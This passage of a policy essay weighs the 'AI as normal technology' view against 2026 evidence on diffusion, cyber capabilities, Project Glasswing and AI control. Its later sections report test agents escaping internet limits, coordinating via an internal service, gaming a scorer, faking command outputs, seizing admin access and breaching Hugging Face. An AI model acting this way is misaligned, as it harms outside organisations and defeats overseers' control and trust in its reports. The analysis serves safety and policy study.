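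If AI takes 30 years to spread, even the slowest of these rules would be in place while three quarters of organisations had yet to start using it. Slow diffusion would give legislators plenty of time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. If AI spreads in five years, the high-risk rules would come after almost everyone had adopted it, and companies, customers and workers would already have built their routines around it. The figure for Illinois slightly understates how long the state took, because it leaves out the time that legislators spent on the bill.

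The curves fitted earlier to the Census results imply that US firms will take roughly nine to twelve years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. That is much closer to the middle case than to the slow one. However, the Census counts any use of AI, and use in consequential tasks may spread much more slowly.

Starting earlier helps, but how much depends on how fast AI spreads. If lawmakers proposed the same 6.7-year rule when 1% of organisations used AI, use would reach 16% instead of 68% in the ten-year case. In the five-year case it would still reach 78%. Winter and Bullock argue on similar grounds in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build their capacity to regulate before the risks are clear, because building it takes so long.

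An early rule is also more likely to fit the technology poorly. The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which led to the ill-fitting definition of a serious incident. A legislature that waits can write a better rule, but may have to impose it on an industry that has already formed.

The same arithmetic applies whenever governments commit not to act for a set period. One version of the federal bill would have stopped states from making certain new rules for three years. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI." In three years, use would rise from 10% to 61% on the five-year curve, but only to 15% on the 30-year curve, in which case Fiefia's objection would be an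 exaggeration.

### Software development as a fast case

Software development is the best available test of fast adoption, because programmers took up AI tools early and use them for work that affects other people. No regulator approves most software before its release, and firms rely on their own controls. Colleagues review a programmer's proposed change, called a "pull request", before adding it to the program, and they can "revert" the change if it causes trouble.

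*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a firm where the number of pull requests doubled while the revert rate, the share of changes that programmers later undid, stayed flat. This is encouraging evidence of adaptation, because the firm handled twice as many changes without a visible fall in their average quality and without needing a new law.

A flat revert rate still means more failures when the number of changes grows. A firm that reverts 3% of its changes has 30 failures a month if it makes 1,000 changes and 60 if it makes 2,000, so its customers would face twice as many faulty updates. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later. And one firm may not be typical, especially if it allows researchers to study it.

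Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the upper end, releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half. MIT Sloan described the work in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the limits lie outside the model. If review, testing and release decisions are holding back the extra code, these ordinary controls protect the public even when adoption is fast. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. In either case, counting the programmers who use AI would greatly exaggerate how much had changed for their customers, and fast diffusion may be less disruptive than one would expect from the adoption curves.

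But the controls cost money, and competition could weaken them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when a person has to approve every AI decision, reviewers tend to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins. A firm whose reviewers have twice as much to read can hire more reviewers, let the queue grow, or accept less careful reviews. The flat revert rate suggests that this firm's choice had not yet done visible harm.

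### What carries over to medicine and finance

Doctors who review AI output would face the same pressure. Suppose a doctor checks 50 AI-drafted treatment plans a day and spends six minutes on each, or five hours in total. If AI doubles the number of plans, the doctor has to either spend ten hours checking them or cut the time for each to three minutes. The hospital's records would show that a doctor had approved every plan, whether the doctor spent six minutes or three on each.

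Fast adoption of AI would be considerably more dangerous in medicine than it has been in software, because medical mistakes are harder to undo. A programmer can test a change on a copy of the program and restore the old version within minutes, but a surgeon cannot reverse an unnecessary operation. Doctors may also take months to discover that a treatment was wrong, so a hospital could double its use of AI several times before it knew the AI's error rate.

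Medicine has strong protections in licensing, device approval and malpractice law. If governments kept them, medicine would probably be one of the last sectors where AI spread fast.

Finance is closer to software in some respects. Computers record every trade, losses appear quickly, and an exchange can halt trading. Governments can also give new duties to existing regulators instead of creating new agencies. Germany has made its financial regulator, BaFin, responsible for checking the AI systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated services, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). BaFin already knows these companies, so it needs much less time than a new regulator would.

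Lending is more like social media. A person who is refused a loan seldom knows whether an AI system made a mistake, and unfair treatment of a whole group shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. If many banks rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, so a hundred banks using it would provide much less independent evidence than a hundred banks using different models. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about security flaws, which attackers can exploit in every application built on the same model.

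Regulators can act against rubber-stamping. The same article reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems focuses on how much an AI system influences an employment decision, so an employer cannot necessarily avoid the rules by having a manager sign off on the system's ranking of applicants. But inspectors would need to find out how managers actually decide, which takes far more work than checking for a signature.

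### What existing law can do from the first day

The calculation of rule lags wrongly treats the time before a new rule as if no law applied. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated, whether or not a company uses AI. A drug company needs approval for a drug that AI designed, and a bank that discriminates breaks the law whatever software it used. Licensing and liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused) apply from the first day without a new AI law, however fast AI spreads.

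This is a strong reply, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that liability works poorly when the cause of a harm is uncertain, and that it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI. Until a court decides whether the hospital, the software firm or the model's developer has to pay for a wrong diagnosis, each may expect one of the others to pay and so have less reason to be careful.

Existing law covers much of what matters in accidents. The victim of a faulty car or device can usually show what happened and identify whom to sue, and a regulator with the power to suspend a licence or halt trading can act while the courts deliberate. If AI spread fast, more people would suffer harm before anyone understood a fault, so fast reporting would matter more than fast legislation. Illinois will require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives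 are in immediate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about accidents would be less justified if AI spread fast, but still reasonable in sectors that already have a capable regulator.

Arms races depend on whether companies need permission to sell. In sectors that require it, such as aviation, a careless company gains little from being early because it cannot sell anything until it meets the same standard as its rivals. Without that requirement, a careless company could take most of a market in five years and settle with its victims a year later. A rule introduced after that would bind the winner, but some of the more careful companies might already have closed. The conclusion that sector regulation can deal with arms races therefore still holds under fast diffusion in licensed sectors, but it fails in most others unless companies expect courts to make them pay for a large share of the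 damage.

Existing liability and licensing law helps least with systemic harms. A translator who loses work because clients now use AI usually has nobody to sue, and no licensing body is responsible for the decline of local newspapers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose stronger safety nets, and taxes on AI companies to pay for public funding of journalism and the arts. These measures need new legislation and money, which in the United States would have to come from the same institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor call hobbled. If AI spread within five years, many people would probably lose their income before such help arrived. Slower diffusion would give legislators more time, but their record on regulating social media suggests they might not use it.

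## What follows if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly?

A capability jump can leave defenders even less time than fast diffusion does, because a single new model can give attackers new abilities before most organisations have heard of it. Slow diffusion does not delay attackers, so the outcome depends largely on how much warning defenders get and how fast they can make repairs.

### Breaks in the trend and thresholds

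A new model can surprise defenders by being much better than past improvement would suggest. Steady progress can also surprise them when it crosses a threshold at which a system that was nearly useless for some purpose becomes useful.

Suppose a cyberattack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 19% of attacks, and at 99% it completes 73%. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new danger to someone who counts completed attacks.

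Steady progress toward dangerous capabilities is easier to prepare for than a sudden jump, which people cannot predict from the trend. But this advantage depends on measuring the trend correctly and knowing roughly where the threshold lies. The difference may not matter much for a hospital with old software, which needs the same repairs in either case.

### Did capabilities jump in 2026?

The research institute Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without this ability to reason at length had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024. The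 two analyses divide the models differently, but both show a clear break in 2024.

The index shows no similar break in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April, slightly below the trend line of 160.1. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, slightly above the line but well within the range Epoch AI expected for a new leading model. The index does not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations.

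Tests of cyber skills show a different pattern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

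The revised estimate matters even without the two exceptional models. Going from one-hour to 16-hour tasks takes four doublings, or 32 months at the November rate and about 19 at the revised rate. An organisation that relied on the November estimate would have expected 16-hour tasks more than a year too late.

AISI does not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can tell that it beat the trend but not by how much. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, so the results understate what they can do.

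GPT-5.5 was unremarkable on the general index but exceptional on the cyber tests. The two scales use different units, so their growth rates can't be compared directly, but a model's distance from each trend is still informative. An average over many skills can hide a jump in a single dangerous one, so governments that watched only general measures could miss it.

Testing only new releases could also miss a jump in capabilities. During its testing, AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It completed one attack in six out of ten attempts and the other in three out of ten. These networks had no active defenders, so the results are much better evidence of what a model can do against a weak target than against a well-run bank.

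### Why defenders might gain more

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from history for relying on defences outside the model and giving defenders the same tools as attackers. Programmers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which analyse the paths a program can take. These tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them.

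Attackers could use the tools too, but defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the software being tested. Software became safer without extraordinary government intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models bring real improvements, but ask why society could not adapt to them as it did to the earlier tools.

The precedent is useful, but older tools mainly find flaws, and a skilled person usually has to work out how to exploit them. The newest models can do much of that work too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and a US government testing centre, describes a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models produced attacks of the most serious kind for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The need for skilled labour has limited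 how many flaws criminals could exploit, and AI is weakening that limit.

Defenders have a lasting advantage because fixing a flaw once stops every attacker from using it. If models eventually find nearly all the serious flaws in a program, its makers can fix them and check new code before release. Attackers benefit mainly while flaws are easy to find but not yet fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore be right that AI will favor defenders in the long run and still underestimate the danger before then.

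Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to be painless. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief period, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset that balance again. Hospitals and power grids now depend on networks much more than they did then, so a brief imbalance could do more damage.

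### Thompson's objection

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that contests between attackers and defenders are a normal part of technological history. His examples are guns and armour, and viruses and antivirus software, which each reached a new equilibrium without destroying the world. He also calls the normal-technology essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI.

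According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he still considers AI abnormal because its dangers are emergent and unknown even to its developers. An emergent capability appears as a model improves, without anyone specifically designing it. Unlike a carmaker, which has a fair idea of what next year's car will do, an AI company has to test a new model to find out what it can do. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raised a similar objection a year earlier, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

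The cyber results of 2026 partly support Thompson. AISI had been testing models for three years, and two models still exceeded its trend by a wide margin. But AISI was already watching cyber skills closely, so the surprise was the size and timing of the advance. Thompson's objection would be much stronger if a model proved dangerous in a field that nobody had thought to test.

General defences help even against an unforeseen danger. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack whatever method the attacker used. Specialised defences are less flexible, because a company that screens orders for dangerous genetic material has to know which material is dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answer Thompson mainly by describing the costs of restrictions and the benefits of resilience. They say little about the part of his objection that concerns whether developers can foresee what their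 models will do. That part does not by itself justify blocking a model's release, but it is a good reason to test widely before release and to prepare defences that don't depend on a correct forecast.

### What early access achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before the public. Anthropic wanted them to be able to repair important software before attackers obtained similar models. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) counts 12 companies in the initial agreement, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

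Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

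In a short commentary, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details and noted that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run, suggest that it was at least among the best at carrying out attacks, although that is a different skill. His complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, since outsiders could not check most of the 10,000 findings.

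By November the gap between finding and fixing had grown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public data by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, but its public register listed 7,349. Garrity counted 5,276 of these as real, distinct flaws. Only 217 had a public fix, about 4% of the flaws he counted and 0.6% of the findings Anthropic claimed. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the register but only 15 fixes.

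Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He analysed 34 and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. This is only one project, but it shows how AI can move work from the people searching for flaws to the people judging the reports.

The count of 217 understates what Glasswing achieved. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's dashboard covers open-source projects, not companies' repairs to their own products. Companies can also patch flaws faster when they control the code. According to Anthropic's May report, business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

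Large software makers have also changed their routines within months, without waiting for a new law. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, including nearly 1,100 in November. In 2025 it averaged around 100 a month. Help Net Security reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and its *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them.

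This is the kind of institutional adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and it happened quickly. But a company can publish a thousand fixes in a month much more easily than a school with one technician can install them. Glasswing gave early access mostly to the organisations best able to use it, which makes sense because their software is so widely used. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and want similar help for organisations with weaker defences.

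### How long do defenders have?

Defenders have an advantage while they can use a capability that attackers cannot freely obtain. Companies can monitor and block users of a closed model, which runs only on the developer's servers, but not people who run an open-weight model privately. The delay before open-weight models catch up is therefore a useful estimate of how long the advantage lasts.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two leading open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. In simulated network attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. The overall lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during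 most of 2025.

Some weak systems will be easy to repair and others will take years, but a simple model assumes that defenders always fix the same fraction of those remaining. If they fix half of the remaining weak systems every h months, the share still exposed after w months is:

0.5^(w/h)

With h = 2 months, a four-month window leaves 0.5^2, or 25%, exposed, and a seven-month window leaves 9%. With h = 6 months, the shares are 63% and 45%. Both values of h are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how fast organisations as a whole repair the flaws that AI finds, but Anthropic's data allow some rough estimates for open-source code.

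By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported serious flaws, or 14%. If they had had the reports for a month on average, fixing half of the flaws would take 4.5 months at that rate. By November, 217 of the 5,083 confirmed flaws reported by Anthropic had a public fix, or 4.3%. Under the same assumption, fixing half would take about 16 months. The November data include less serious flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave until later, so the two estimates don't prove that repairs slowed.

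| Time to fix half of what remains | Basis | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Assumption | 25% | 9% |
| 4.5 months | Rough estimate from May data | 54% | 34% |
| 6 months | Assumption | 63% | 45% |
| 16 months | Rough estimate from November data | 84% | 74% |

Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That sounds much faster than any of these rates, presumably because the average covers only the minority of flaws that already had patches.

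All these estimates concern writing a patch, but users are safe only after they install it. Software makers conventionally wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, to give themselves time to fix it. If a patch takes three months to appear, a window of four to seven months leaves users one to four months to install it. Even if half of the remaining users installed it every two months, 71% would still be exposed at the end of a four-month window, and 25% at the end of a seven-month window.

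A hospital's system can also have more than one flaw. If it started with ten and 9% of flaws remain, there is about a 60% chance that at least one is left. The hospital could still be safe if an intruder can't get far into its network, which is why Anthropic's advice includes access controls and detailed logs as well as faster patching.

Patches can put users who are slow to install them in more danger, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's November review, Google's security researchers found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help. For users who don't update quickly, the release of a patch may then matter more than the release of the next open-weight model. After attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, the US government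 gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, according to Hackaday.

Most unrepaired flaws do no harm. Hackaday notes that researchers had catalogued about 95,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, but only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had used. Defenders can make a lot of progress by repairing those first. This is probably the best evidence that the large shares of systems left exposed exaggerate the danger. However, the list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and attackers may use many more flaws once AI makes each attack easier to prepare.

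It is uncertain how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, one would do so between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, it was well behind the leading closed models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the closed models, and it produced none of the most serious attacks on Chrome's software.

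Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. A company would not use an agent that failed nine times out of ten, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The capability–reliability gap that slows AI's spread through ordinary business is therefore a weaker protection against misuse. However, the simulation did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and real defenders may notice the failed attempts.

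Kapoor and Narayanan also expect open-weight models to be only months behind, and conclude that restricting access can help only briefly. The calculation supports their view that defenders should use that time to make repairs. It also shows that success depends on institutions acting within months, much faster than Kapoor and Narayanan expect most organisations to change.

### Why biology is different

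In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with instructions for making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how. AI can help plan the work and explain mistakes, but it does not remove these physical steps.

Each physical step also gives defenders a chance to intervene. Companies that make synthetic genetic material can screen orders, and governments can track access to dangerous substances. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such measures, which governments can introduce before any jump in capability, without knowing which model will cause it.

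The evidence on how much AI helps beginners is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes findings from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Compared with using only the internet, AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help.

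*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a less alarming result. It describes a randomised trial of 153 novices, which found no significant benefit from AI on the main measure of success. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more capable people, so the trial is stronger evidence about practical work than a test of written plans. The two results are compatible, since AI could greatly improve a beginner's plan without making the beginner much better at carrying it out.

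A null result does not show that the effect is zero. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and AI raised the true success rate from 20% to 30%. A trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. It could easily miss an improvement this size, although it would probably detect a very large one.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. The index does not measure laboratory skills, so the increase does not show that novices would now do better, but the trial gives little reassurance about the newer models. If one of them did make novices much more capable, nothing like a software update could be sent to everyone at risk, so screening and control of materials would have to be in place already.

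## Can AI do serious harm before it is widely adopted?

Software repairs and the screening of genetic material protect people against someone who has obtained a finished model. A model could also do damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little weight to this possibility because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's effects. They worry more about races to deploy products than about races to develop better methods, and they think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers.

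Whether AI has to be deployed before it can do serious harm depends on what counts as deployment. A model can't hurt anyone until somebody runs it, but developers run their models constantly during training and testing, often with access to a browser and other software. If these runs count as deployment, the premise that harm requires deployment is true almost by definition, but it gives little reassurance because deployment begins long before there is a product. If deployment means giving a model to customers, the premise is an empirical claim, and a single serious accident in a laboratory could count against it.

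### Trust earned in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against the risk of catastrophic misalignment is that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. A company might first let an AI agent sort invoices, then suggest payments for a clerk to approve, then pay bills under $100 by itself, and pay larger ones only after a year. An agent that misunderstood its instructions would probably make a small mistake early on, such as paying the wrong supplier $60, and the company would then fix or withdraw it.

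Introducing an AI agent to a company in stages limits harm only if the agent's power comes from permissions that people grant. The agent can't lose $1 million while the bank refuses any payment it makes above $100. But if it could find and use the finance director's password, those stages would no longer limit the damage.

AI companies also often reverse the order of the stages. An accounts department starts with easy tasks to get useful work at low risk, whereas a developer testing for dangerous abilities starts with very hard tasks, often with some safeguards switched off, to find out the most a model can do. The developer therefore gives the model dangerous tasks before anyone has reason to trust it, and everyone else's safety depends on how well the developer has isolated the test.

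Narayanan and Kapoor also expect badly designed agents to fail harmlessly. Their example is an agent trained to play a boat-racing game through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for achieving a goal. The agent learned to circle the same few targets for points instead of finishing the race. They accept that training a system to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious for producing such results, but they think these agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations.

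### Control without alignment

Alignment changes an AI system itself, usually through extra training, to make it less likely to do harm. Control consists of limits people place outside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor believe good control can keep AI safe even if nobody knows how to make a model reliably follow its developer's intentions.

Narayanan and Kapoor look for methods between leaving every safety decision to the model and having a person approve each action. Many come from computer security and engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system can use only the data and tools that its task requires, so the accounts agent could read invoices but not salary records. The company could also make payments reversible for a day, have the agent pass unusual invoices to a person, and use a simpler program to check each payment against a list of approved suppliers. The company wouldn't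 need to know whether a bad payment came from confusion or deception, although a deceptive agent would be more likely to look for a way around the checks.

Some tasks happen too fast for people to supervise each step. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where engineers build narrow automated tools for the parts that need superhuman speed, while people keep control of the whole plant.

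Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that control is important, but mainly while AI is still close to human level, when they expect it to buy time for better methods. They argue that relying on it after that would be like relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency. Ordinary security assumes that attackers will put limited effort into any one target. Intelligence agencies cannot assume this about their enemies, so they also carefully check whether their own staff are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, although its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

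The comparison with intelligence agencies fits only if AI becomes far more capable than people with their own AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will not, and their predictions about forecasting and persuasion partly test this belief.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The test measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the model's instructions were to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI did not intend the agents to attack a real company, but they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and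 went looking for them.

There had been warning signs for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Some also got around the limits on their internet access. An internal team observed both behaviours around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a cyber test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents had reached the internet again by the next day.

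Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and blocked the test. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Meanwhile, agents in a separate run had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research computing system.

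OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The damage to Hugging Face is less clear. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* says the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from an opinion article.

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. The main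 model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. According to their written reasoning, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators rarely found signs that agents were trying to deceive people, but more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked outputs that made it look as if an agent had run a different command. The fakes they saw were all simple tests and easy to notice.

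Other companies have had similar incidents. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six further instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

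### A new danger or poor security?

If deployment means giving a model to customers, the Hugging Face attack is a counterexample to the claim that risks arise at deployment. The main model had no customers, and the company it harmed had not agreed to use it. Slow diffusion could not have helped, because the model had not begun to diffuse. Staged trust did not protect Hugging Face either, since nobody had given the agents permission to enter its systems.

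The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between an AI system's capability and its power, which depends on the access people give it. In July, agents used their capability to gain access through credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws that nobody had fixed. Like the boat-racing agent, they pursued a score in a way their developer had not intended, but they were capable enough to break into another company.

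Many security specialists see the incident as a failure of ordinary precautions. AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, as saying that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also objects to the word "rogue", on the grounds that it makes software sound human.

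Experts who spoke to Scientific American took a position between these views. One said the agents stood out for combining several weaknesses and persisting until they reached a live system, though they had not invented a wholly new method of hacking. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had malicious goals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

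OpenAI's evidence gives some support to the security specialists. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked the systems around them during the same kind of test. When the agents ran with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also took the automatic system that reviews agents' actions in its products, ran it on some of the July records, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In both cases OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, which the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover.

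A hundredfold reduction would still not make a large test safe. It would leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and one agent that finds a way out can tell the others. Combined safeguards can also fail when there are many agents. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If 1,200 agents each made one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Ordinary security methods can work against AI agents, but they may have to be much stricter than a company would need for 1,200 human employees, few of whom would try to break in anywhere.

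### Narayanan and Kapoor's response

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

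Given these admissions, the premise about deployment should be revised to say that risks can begin as soon as someone runs a capable agent that has, or can obtain, access to real systems. This keeps Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on access and control, but it means that developers have to apply the controls from the start of training and that customers' caution comes too late to help.

They still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem and think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. In their view, OpenAI failed to use known methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't agree that old security methods are enough for AI agents, and write that control "is not a solved problem". They want research into better methods, practical tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies to make sure people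 use these tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

This is more cautious than in September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor thought control did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They can still say that no breakthrough was necessary in July. But they now expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it, so their safety argument depends more explicitly on what companies and governments decide.

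Market forces are also a weaker reason for optimism than before. A customer will stop paying for an agent that makes expensive mistakes, but an internal test has no customers, so its failures may cost the developer nothing until they affect someone else. Liability would help, because OpenAI would expect to pay for damage its tests caused at Hugging Face.

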